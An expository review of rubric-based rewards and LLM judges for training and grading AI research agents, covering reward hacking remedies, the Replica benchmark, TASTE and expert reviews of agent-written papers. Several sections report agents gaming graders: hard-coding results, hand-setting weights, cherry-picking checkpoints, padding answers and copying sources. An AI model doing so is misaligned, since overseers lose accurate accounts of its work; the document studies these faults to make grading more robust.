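If nobody can list the faults in advance, one response is to watch for them as they appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) noticed that rubrics written before training mostly describe what a good answer contains. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, even if it includes an irrelevant remark about solubility.

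In Scale AI's method, the current model and an earlier version answer the same question. Another language model compares eight such pairs of answers, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes roughly eight new items. Some of these address padding directly, such as one requiring that the answer "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

Rezaei and colleagues compared this with training on fixed, human-written rubrics. On expert questions, the rubric score rose from 39.2% to 41.5%, and accuracy on the multiple-choice science test from 36.2% to 38.1%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the share of comparisons won rose from 46.4% to 55.0%.

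Much of the AlpacaEval gain seems to come from length. After a statistical adjustment for length, the improvement is 2.4 points instead of 8.6. Training on the fixed rubrics had raised the raw win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the adjusted rate stayed at about 28%. Updating the rubrics produced a modest improvement that length doesn't explain.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to long research reports. For each question, a language model reads several reports by the model in training and the searches behind them. It then writes positive items for useful findings that the rubric lacks and negative items for bad habits in the reports, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. A program then discards items on which all the reports score the same and keeps those whose scores vary most.

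Training without these new items lowered the average benchmark score by up to 2 points. The full reinforcement learning run raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so updating the rubrics seems to account for a small part of the gain. The comparison removed positive and negative items together, so it can't show what the penalties contributed.

The benchmarks also use rubrics and may miss the same faults. Shao and colleagues also tested their model on 47 questions about genetic variants that cause disease. One of the four measures, called evidence synthesis, records only whether the report contains a statement about how its sources relate to one another, so a report can satisfy it with a mistaken statement.

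### Penalties and other remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the clearest test of added penalties. Its full method rewrites each group of items as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Before any training, an unnecessary high-risk test lowered an answer's score under this reward by 5.8 points. After training, appropriateness was 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The penalties clearly changed the reward, but their effect on the trained model is less certain. They also work only against faults that someone has specified.

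A gate is stricter and can work where part of the task has a known answer. *LongTraceRL* (2026), which trains models to reason over long documents, gives rubric credit only when the final answer is correct. Without this condition, the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1 and the model drifted toward listing names and other entities from the documents, yet its combined reward ended up higher. Most research has no final answer that a program can check.

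Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead left out a random selection of rubric items at every training step, so that a shortcut that satisfies one item earns nothing whenever that item is missing. This reduced the decline in science but did not prevent it. A stronger judge's score for the model fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the items were left out, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training.

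The gains were largest on items about comparisons and limitations. With half the items missing in training, the 8-billion-parameter model met 55.9% of the comparison items in a test of scientific answers, up from 41.9%, and 64.8% of the limitation items, up from 52.4%. On items that asked for examples, it improved only from 59.5% to 63.4%. A smaller model showed no such gain at the same setting.

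Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the items on which a model's answers differ most. In medicine, this scored 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that the extra weight may fall on the items the model is learning to exploit. *DR Tulu* uses a similar measure to decide which items to keep, but it also writes new ones throughout training, which may limit the damage.

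## Replica: a rubric of five broad judgments used to train a research agent

Most remedies for reward hacking keep a rubric's small items and change how their marks combine. A more radical option is to drop those items and ask the judge a few broad questions. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduced Faraday, a research agent trained on rewards from such broad judgments, and Replica, a collection of 310 replication tasks for training and testing it. A Replica rubric produces five scores between 0 and 1 and takes their unweighted average as the total, whereas PaperBench splits a paper into hundreds of pass-or-fail items.

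Inherent, an AI research company, argues that an agent can reproduce a plot perfectly without replicating the research. A successful replication also needs sound experimental design and faithfulness to the paper's claims.

### One missing figure and one hour

Each task starts from a published paper with one experimental figure removed. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, a graphics processor and 60 minutes. It has to write the code, run the experiments, draw the figure and write up what it did. Many of the original experiments would take far longer than an hour, so the agent may use a smaller model or fewer runs if it explains the change. Under the instructions, reproducing the claim and the overall trend matters more than matching individual data points.

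The tasks come from 100 papers. The researchers trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine learning and kept the rest, from fields such as materials science and weather forecasting, for testing. They removed the figure to keep the agent focused on the experiment and to make cheating easier to detect. To get the original curves, an agent has to find them online, which the judge can see in the session record.

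### A rubric written without the figure

A language model writes a separate rubric for each task. It isn't shown the original figure either, so it has to infer from the paper what the figure was meant to establish. One published example concerns a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network that processes sequences. The missing figure was meant to show whether extra "peephole" connections help the network learn precise timing. In the rubric, one curve for each type of network is expected because other figures in the paper make the same comparison, while a logarithmic axis is only plausible.

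Hiding the figure from the rubric's writer prevents the rubric from demanding details that the agent couldn't know. It also pushes the writer to focus on the experiment's purpose rather than the plot's appearance. But the writer can guess wrong about what the figure contained.

For most dimensions, the rubric describes what earns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below gives the descriptions for 0.5 from the LSTM example.

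| Dimension | What the judge assesses | What earns about half marks |
|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | Whether the figure has the right axes, panels and curves | Correct axes, but a curve for only one network |
| Claim reproduction | Whether the results support the paper's claim | The advantage appears at only one setting, and the agent admits this |
| Implementation fidelity | Whether the experiment tests what the paper describes | Both networks are present, but one of the three peephole connections is missing |
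| Experimental effort | Whether the agent used its time and computing power to get the comparison working | No description given |
| Scientific integrity | Whether the agent did the work without cheating | Not part of the figure's own rubric |

The judge is GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding program Codex. It assesses the whole session, including the code, the results and the write-up. Unlike PaperBench's judge, it examines the code and the outputs together, so it can detect when an agent tuned only one side of a comparison. "Implementation fidelity" is also broad enough that the judge can deduct marks for this fault even if nobody foresaw it.

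Research on other tasks gives some support to grading this way. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which, on tasks where completeness mattered, judges that assessed the whole work with a detailed rubric outperformed judges that marked separate items. Splitting the work can make it harder to notice that something important is missing.

### How much weight rests on judgment

Each dimension carries 20% of the score. For claim reproduction and implementation fidelity, the judge must decide whether the results and the design are sound, so at least 40% of the score is interpretive in the strict sense. Effort and integrity concern the agent's conduct, but the judge still has to weigh the whole session to score them. If those two also count as interpretive, the share rises to 80%, and only visual fidelity is mostly checkable.

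These figures are upper estimates, because a judge can settle parts of every dimension by looking, such as whether the agent built both networks. Even so, 40% is far more than the 14.3% that DEER gives to the soundness of a report's analysis.

Each dimension counts for 20% no matter how many requirements the rubric's writer lists under it, so the balance depends on which dimensions the designers chose. Visual fidelity and claim reproduction both depend heavily on the finished figure, and together they count for 40%. If the designers had merged them, each of the four resulting dimensions would have counted for 25%.

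### What a hard-coded result can earn

An average lets strength on one dimension make up for failure on another. Let $V$, $C$, $I$, $E$ and $H$ be the scores for visual fidelity, claim reproduction, implementation fidelity, effort and integrity (honesty):

$$S = \frac{V + C + I + E + H}{5}.$$

Suppose a paper shows that an agent can discover useful skills and apply them to new tasks. A replication uses hand-written skills, skips the discovery and produces a figure that looks right. The judge might give it full marks for the figure and the claim, 0 for implementation, and 0.5 each for effort and integrity, for a total of 0.6.

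Suppose another replication builds the real discovery process but runs out of time. Its figure is incomplete and doesn't show the effect, so the replication gets 0.5 for visual fidelity and 0 for the claim. With full marks for implementation and integrity and 0.5 for effort, it averages 0.6, the same as the first replication, although only the second tested the paper's idea.

According to Faraday's instructions, fabricated results will score 0. But the five dimensions are averaged equally, so the total is 0 only if the judge gives 0 on all of them, and a zero for integrity alone loses only 20% of the possible score. The judge can, however, lower several scores for the same fault. In the LSTM example, made-up curves also get 0 for claim reproduction. Designers of small rubric items try to avoid such overlap, but here it partly offsets the leniency of the average.

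A gate that capped the total at the implementation score would be more reliable, because the hand-written skills would earn nothing and the unfinished replication would still score 0.6. This matters in training because Faraday learned through a version of GRPO with eight attempts per task, so a hard-coded attempt that scores 0.6 becomes more likely whenever the other attempts average less than that.

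### How well the judge agrees with experts

The researchers compared the rubric judge with a plain judge, which used the same model but was given the same general instructions for every task. People with relevant expertise ranked six attempts at the same figure, using their own sense of what makes a good replication. In total, 19 people produced 76 rankings on ten tasks.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, two rankings order a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs the same way, so a tau of 0 means they agree on half the pairs, as expected by chance.

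| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Plain judge and an expert | 0.15 | about 58% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the plain judge | 0.46 | 73% |

Experts sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the pairs that the two judges ordered differently, a small advantage that could be due to chance (p = 0.109). The researchers also chose the tasks where the two judges disagreed most. When the judges order a pair differently, at least one of them must disagree with any expert who ranks it, so agreement may well be higher on ordinary tasks.

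The rubric made the judge more consistent. Averaging three scores from the rubric judge reduced the noise as much as averaging eight from the plain judge. This consistency helps in training, where random variation in the scores can push the model in the wrong direction.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge can be consistent and still wrong, just as a bathroom scale can read five kilos too high every time. It can reliably prefer tidy write-ups, and repeating the test will produce the same ranking. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, classes agreement between repeated runs as a measure of random variation in a model's output. To find out how often a judge is right, evaluators need verdicts known to be correct. In Zhu's test, which had such verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only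 0.1% of those present.

Replica's figures allow a rough check of whether the judge and the experts value the same things. If both were noisy readings of one underlying quality, their agreement with each other would be about the geometric mean of the agreement between experts and the agreement between runs of the judge:

$$\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.66} \approx 0.44 .$$

The actual figure is 0.19, or 43% of the expected figure. For the plain judge, the expected figure is 0.37 and the actual one is 0.15, or 40%. By this estimate, the rubric made the judge more consistent but did not bring it much closer to what experts look for. The estimate is crude because the formula was designed for ordinary correlations and the study covered only ten tasks.

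Other studies have found the same gap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the wording of rubrics raised agreement among judges but not their agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models rated legal reasoning and agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09). Each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.16 to 0.33). But the annotators agreed so little that their average was an unreliable standard.

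Human raters agreed much more closely in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), where nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.97. One small, older model gave the same score in three runs for 97% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the human average.

Shared headings can also create agreement. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) had language models write their own rubrics before grading and found almost no agreement between them. Giving the models the same dimension names, with no further content, more than doubled the agreement. Some of the Replica judge's consistency may therefore come from using the same five headings every time.

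### What Faraday learned

Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments and interprets the results, but hands the programming to GPT-5.5. On 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks, the rubric judge scored Faraday higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone.

Faraday had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on scores from the same judge. The researchers tried to narrow the gap by having Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback, but GPT-5.5's scores hardly changed. Faraday's lead therefore doesn't seem to come only from having better information about the criteria, although Faraday may still have learned habits that this judge scores highly.

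The most persuasive evidence comes from individual attempts. One figure in a paper on the Darwin-Gödel Machine reports a test of whether agents that improve their own code keep their advantage when moved to other models and programming languages. Faraday ran the search for improved agents and transferred the best one. The competing attempt skipped the search, which was the process under test, and hard-coded an agent that the search was supposed to have discovered.

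Another figure concerns Voyager, a program that builds up a library of skills and applies them to new crafting tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied a library that already contained the necessary skills, while Faraday had its agent learn them first.

In a task from the LSTM paper, training failed at first for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 steered its network toward the desired behavior, then picked a favorable saved version to plot.

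Claude's Voyager attempt could have passed separate rubric items for having a skill library, running the new tasks and plotting the results. But the researchers picked these examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so the examples don't show how common hard-coding was.

Across the training tasks, Faraday did better than the other agents on effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity, but only roughly matched Claude on implementation fidelity and integrity. Hard-coding should lower those last two scores, so either Claude rarely did it or Faraday lost as many marks for other faults.

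In a second human study, 11 people compared Faraday's attempts with those of Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. They placed Faraday above both in 29 of 41 rankings, about twice as often as random ordering would, and placed at least one competitor above it in the other 12. The study included only Faraday attempts that the judge had scored at least 0.2 higher than both competitors' attempts, a gap equal to a full mark on one dimension. The result therefore supports the judge's verdicts when the score gap is large, but it doesn't show which agent experts would prefer on average.

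It is also unclear how much the five dimensions contributed to Faraday's improvement. The researchers tried training Faraday without the coding assistant and, separately, without a step in which the judge decides which parts of a session deserve the most credit. Training became unstable and collapsed in both cases. Neither test replaced the rubric with the plain judge or with a list of small items, so it is unknown whether Faraday would have learned as much from those.

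### Ten specific items and seven general guidelines

Specific items and broad judgments can also be used together. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans, which nobody carried out. A language model read a published paper, described the problem it addressed and drafted 15 items that a good plan would have to meet. A second model cut the list to ten. Unlike Replica's rubric writer, the first model saw the whole paper, but it was instructed to leave out trivial details and results that nobody could have predicted.

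The judge then checks the part of the plan relevant to each item against seven general guidelines. Among other things, the plan must be specific, have no overlooked flaws, give good reasons for its choices and avoid unnecessary cost and effort. An item counts only if the judge finds no guideline violations, and the score is the fraction of items that count.

An item therefore counts only if the plan satisfies all seven guidelines. If a plan had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each one, an item would count only 48% of the time ($0.9^7$). Replica averages its scores instead, so 0.9 on every dimension gives 0.9. Requiring all seven guidelines also makes it harder to earn credit for merely mentioning a requirement.

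Both parts of the rubric seem to help. After training on both, a small model's plans met 29.7% of the items, compared with 12.0% for the untrained model. The figure was 19.8% when training left out the general guidelines and 20.9% when it left out the specific items. A stronger model graded all these plans using both parts of the rubric, so the test favored the version that had trained on both.

Goel and colleagues also asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans that a larger model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, and the table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan.

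| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts' preference on soundness is better evidence than Replica's human study, because Goel and colleagues didn't select plans by the judge's scores. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. The overall improvement was modest, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

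The low figure for feasibility is more surprising, since one of the seven guidelines covers cost and effort. A copy of the untrained model served as the judge during training, and it rated the plans as increasingly efficient. A stronger model not used in training rated them as less efficient over time. The overall scores also diverged after about 120 steps, when the training judge's score kept rising but the stronger model's did not. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the weaker judge, even though Goel and colleagues had limited every plan to 750 words. They used the version from step 100.

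## Whether soundness can be graded reliably: TASTE, rTaste and expert readings of agents' research

Designers who fill a rubric with checkable items have a good defense, because judges make too many mistakes about soundness for those verdicts to control much of the score. Replica's judge ordered only about 60% of pairs the same way as an expert, while PaperBench's judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 on much narrower items. If a verdict on soundness is little better than chance, giving it 30% of the total adds a lot of noise to the score.

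### Choosing between two research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers some of the best evidence for this defense. The benchmark measures how often a language model prefers the same AI safety proposal as an experienced researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored them from 1 to 5.

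Four researchers scored the proposals for each question independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

The researchers' first preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments that the researcher reported being strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues kept those judgments and required the two proposals to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would match the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

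Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum.

The 77% describes fairly easy cases, because the selection removed pairs that looked close or left the researcher unsure. It also measures agreement, which differs from being right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability *h*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

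$$h^2 + (1-h)^2 ,$$

so 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that matches 60% of the labels picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. If the experts share mistaken beliefs, however, the 87% is too high.

Some of the disagreement was about things other than soundness. In transcripts of the discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, 9% because someone didn't know of earlier work, and 6% because both researchers found the text confusing. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and ease differently. A rubric item that covers only whether a conclusion follows from the evidence would avoid some of these disputes, so experts might agree on it more often.

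### How a judge's errors combine with an item's weight

Suppose an interpretive item has weight *w*, and the judge's verdict is right with probability *q* whether the work is sound or not. Sound work earns $wq$ on average and unsound work earns $w(1-q)$, so the average difference between them is

$$w(2q-1).$$

The noise, meaning the standard deviation of the points that one verdict contributes, is

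$$w\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

TASTE's percentages can illustrate the size of the problem, although they come from choices between pairs of proposals and a rubric item needs a verdict on one finished piece of work. Suppose a judge marks a sound and an unsound piece independently, getting each right with probability $q$, and flips a coin when the marks are equal. It then picks the sound piece with probability $q^2 + q(1-q) = q$, which is also its accuracy on a single piece.

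| Judge's accuracy | Average difference at a weight of 0.3 | Noise at a weight of 0.3 | Difference divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.147 | 0.41 |
| 0.77 | 0.162 | 0.126 | 1.28 |

With the weaker judge, the noise is more than twice the difference the item is supposed to detect. Doubling the weight doubles both numbers, so the last column stays the same. A larger weight makes the item count for more but doesn't make it more reliable. If the judge's accuracy is below 0.5, unsound work scores higher on average, and a larger weight increases its advantage. At an accuracy of 0.41, the lowest in TASTE, a weight of 0.3 would give unsound work an average advantage of 5.4 points.

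The defense is therefore right about a single verdict from a weak judge. But a checkable item may not do better, because it can be marked perfectly and still reveal little about soundness. Suppose 95% of sound studies and 90% of unsound ones include a log of every run. A judge that never makes a mistake about the logs would get a ratio of about 0.2, half that of the judge that is right about soundness 60% of the time.

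Many verdicts together are also more reliable than one. Suppose one agent's work is sound on 60% of tasks and another's on 40%, and a judge gives one verdict per task. If the judge is perfect, the expected gap between the agents reaches two standard errors at about 48 tasks. This takes about 170 tasks if the judge's accuracy is 0.77, and about 1,250 if it is 0.60. PaperBench has 20 papers and PaperBenchX has 93 tasks, so a weak judge would make it much harder to tell agents apart on benchmarks of this size.

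Grading the same work several times looks like a cheaper solution. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But repeated verdicts from one model tend to share the same errors. If the errors of any two gradings have correlation $\rho$, averaging *n* of them multiplies the noise by

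$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}} .$$

With a correlation of 0.5, repetition cannot reduce the noise below 71% of its original level. Replica's judge ordered 83% of pairs the same way on a second run, which suggests that it would also repeat many of its disagreements with the experts.

Baig and colleagues found two errors of this kind. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders, as they did, can reduce this error. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions discouraged this. Grading again with the same prompt would repeat this error.

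### Running every proposed experiment

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the experts and the models had to imagine how the research would go. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) had AI systems carry out the proposals before judging them. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, each model working once alone and once as a team of several copies. Each time, the model had to propose five "minimum viable experiments", tests that take few resources and show whether a direction deserves more work.

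Before any experiment ran, the model set a numerical threshold for each one, estimated the chance that the result would pass it, and ranked the five. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then tried to run each experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones, with one graphics processor and 45 minutes. A program reran the evaluation on a clean machine. Three models then audited the results, using the plan, the executor's notes, the files and the output of the rerun.

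The auditors and two other judges, who searched for earlier work, found 194 of 415 experiments (47%) sound, valuable and new. Reviewers considered 73 of those non-obvious and more than a check or rerun of the original paper. Most experiments were sound, and those that fell short usually repeated earlier work or had little research value.

The models were worse at judging which of their own experiments were worth running. Their first choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it matched more often than the experiment the model had written first. The models' forecasts were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans.

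GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments produced evidence that reviewers found informative about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's. The rest ran as planned but left the question open, so a rubric that checks whether an experiment followed its plan would give both models similar marks.

The other finding, about thresholds, comes from four cases in which models proposed nearly the same test: whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three plans had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their results passed. The fourth had set it at 8 points, and its result failed. The item "the result meets the stated threshold" is easy to mark without error, but here it would fail one of four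 studies that support the same conclusion.

The count of 194 depends on verdicts from language models. Two of the three auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the six models that proposed experiments. They had the two highest averages when working alone, 3.3 and 3.0 good experiments out of five, compared with 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.4 for Fable 5.1. The auditors weren't told which model proposed each experiment, and the order of these four models changed from paper to paper, so the pattern may be chance. It could also mean that a model is more likely to approve the kind of experiment it would propose itself.

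Some research tasks can be graded by their outcome instead of by auditors. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate agent writes the code. The benchmark measures how much computing time the model needs to reach the score of the best human expert. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

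The best models can therefore show good experimental judgment even when they can't predict which proposals experts prefer. But Sherburn's method needs a task with a final performance score, and a high score doesn't show that the model's explanation for it is correct. Much research has no such score, so someone has to read the work.

### Two papers graded by researchers who had studied the same question

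Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts do this reading in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on personas and one on TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, graphics processors, web access and $3,000 for model use to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

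The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. They had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which comparisons mattered and where an easy approach would fail. The agents could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
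| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original authors. On quality, the reviewers complained that the agents chose data and experiments without a principled basis and drew conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

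Kirgis and colleagues also examined the agents' logs. The table below lists some of the faults next to items that might appear in a rubric that checks for completed steps.

| Possible item | Likely mark | Fault in the agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tests its hypotheses on data | Pass | The datasets were small and hand-picked, or synthetic |
| The paper reports negative results | Pass | The experiments were too small to support them, but the paper presented them as real findings |
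| The agent responds to reviews of its draft | Pass | It added caveats and kept the flawed design |
| The agent explores several directions | Pass | It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that |
| The paper meets the length limit | Fail | The agent ignored the limit |

The last row shows that a list of steps can catch real faults. The agents broke several explicit rules, and both papers would have failed the conference's technical requirements. Each agent also spent less than half its budget for model use, even though neither paper met the agent's own standard for success. A program could easily check for these faults, but an agent that fixed them all could still submit a paper whose conclusions don't follow.

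This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of the failures. Models have improved since then, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees when given tasks from the group's own work.

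Experts are not consistently reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would agree on 63% of decisions, so the actual agreement of about 75% is modestly better than chance.

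Large differences in quality are easier to judge. In TASTE, agreement between confident researchers who compared answers to the same question rose from 68% to 83% when the scores differed by at least two points, though fewer than 20 pairs had a gap that large. The agents in the two case studies asked AI reviewers to comment on their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found.

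AI judges can therefore notice serious faults in finished research. But these two papers don't show how often the judges would wrongly reject sound work, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about both. A fair test would include good papers and measure how often judges accept flawed work and how often they reject sound work.

### Giving the judge more to work with

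Telling a judge what to look for can improve its grading. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested this by giving six inexpensive judges three amounts of guidance for grading the same answers to 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin measured their reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between judges.

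| What the judges received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and scoring levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| The question and the student's answer only | 0.628 |

Nearly all the benefit came from giving the judges the official answer, and removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference. Without the official answer, the judges were also more lenient, raising scores by 7.4 percentage points. In the main experiment, more expensive judges were no better, and grading the same work repeatedly brought no measurable improvement.

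These results are encouraging for replication, where the original paper can serve as the answer, but less so for original research, because nobody knows the answer in advance. An expert can still give the judge subject knowledge, such as which baseline is hard to beat or which confounding factor ruined earlier studies. Such guidance raised agreement among DEER's judges without turning each fact into a scored item.

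TASTE shows that such guidance can help model judges, but that they don't always follow it. Fable 5 matched 46% of the labels without the scoring instructions given to the human researchers, and 60% with them. The same instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared one, though with only 18 such pairs, this amounts to about three more correct choices. The result still suggests that removing a distraction can work better than warning the judge about it.

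A judge that can run code can also test its doubts. In the earlier forecasting example, it could try the same forty settings on the reduced version and see whether the gap in accuracy disappears. It could then judge whether the comparison was fair based partly on the size of that gap.

Rerunning the agent's script is less useful because it only confirms that the code produces the reported result. Kanke's reruns repeated the executor's own code to confirm this, and left the auditors to decide whether the code was right. New experiments by the judge can be expensive, and the judge still has to choose which ones to run.

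In TASTE, comparing two proposals directly made little difference. Fable 5 reached 60% when it saw both proposals and 58% when it scored them one at a time. The order in which a judge sees the two pieces can also affect a comparison. Nor can a comparison show whether either piece is sound, since a judge asked to compare the two rejected papers from the case studies would have to name a winner.

The remaining option is to have experts read a sample and use their verdicts to correct the judge's. Let *p* be the share of all works that the judge passes. If its accuracy *q* is the same for sound and unsound work, the true share of sound work is

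$$r = \frac{p-(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

Suppose experts read 100 works and the judge is right on 77 of them. If the judge passes 65% of the full set, the formula gives 78% as the share of sound work. But with a sample of 100, the judge's accuracy is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the true share could be from about 71% to 89%. If the judge passes unsound work more often than it fails sound work, the formula needs a separate rate for each error, and estimating both takes a larger sample.

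This helps only if the experts' verdicts are good. TASTE's results suggest giving experts time to discuss their disagreements and letting them abstain when they are unsure, although the correction then applies only to the clearer cases. Even with good verdicts, a very weak judge is hard to correct, because the formula divides by $2q-1$. Any error in the pass rate grows fivefold when the judge's accuracy, $q$, is 0.60, but less than twofold when it is 0.77.

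## How to audit a rubric's weights

A rubric can give a misleading score even when the judge marks every item correctly, because its weights may put most of the score on things that matter little. Anyone who has the items and their weights can start checking for this before an agent does any work. A full audit also needs experts and some finished work to grade. It has seven steps:

1. Compute the effective weight of every item.
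2. Have two people label each item as checkable or interpretive, and measure how often they agree.
3. Report the count share and the weight share of each kind.
4. Ask experts what good work must achieve and which items are essential.
5. Compare their answers with the weights.
6. Test whether the score predicts an outcome that doesn't depend on the rubric.
7. Grade work that someone has built to pass every checkable item while being unsound.

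### Computing the weights and labeling the items

In a tree-shaped rubric, the auditor multiplies the weights along the path down to each item. If some items apply only to some tasks, the auditor has to compute the shares for each task separately. The auditor then averages the shares the way the benchmark averages its scores. Otherwise one very long rubric, such as PaperBench's "pinn" rubric, could dominate the shares.

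Some of the weight may also go to items that almost any submission meets. An auditor can measure how much by grading a submission that does nothing. Poeltl and colleagues say that an agent would generally score around 50% on MBABench-2.0, the benchmark of financial spreadsheets, by returning the input file unchanged. An agent that scores 90% has therefore earned about 80% of the points that its own work could add.

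The labels should depend on what a grader must do to decide whether an item is met, because the item's wording is a poor guide to how easy it is to check. When Rao and Callison-Burch sorted ResearcherBench's items by keyword, their two judges disagreed most often on items about quantities, which sound easy to check. The disagreement rate for those items was 36.7%, though it comes from only 30 verdicts.

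Two labelers can agree on most items and still disagree about every interpretive one. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose the two labelers each call a different item in the twenty-item tree interpretive. They agree on 18 of 20 labels, or 90%. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$), so kappa is about −0.05. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same effect in chemistry grading, where a judge matched the human grader on 93% of the answers for one item but had a kappa of zero. Nearly every answer met that item, so a judge that passed them all would have matched the human grader as often.

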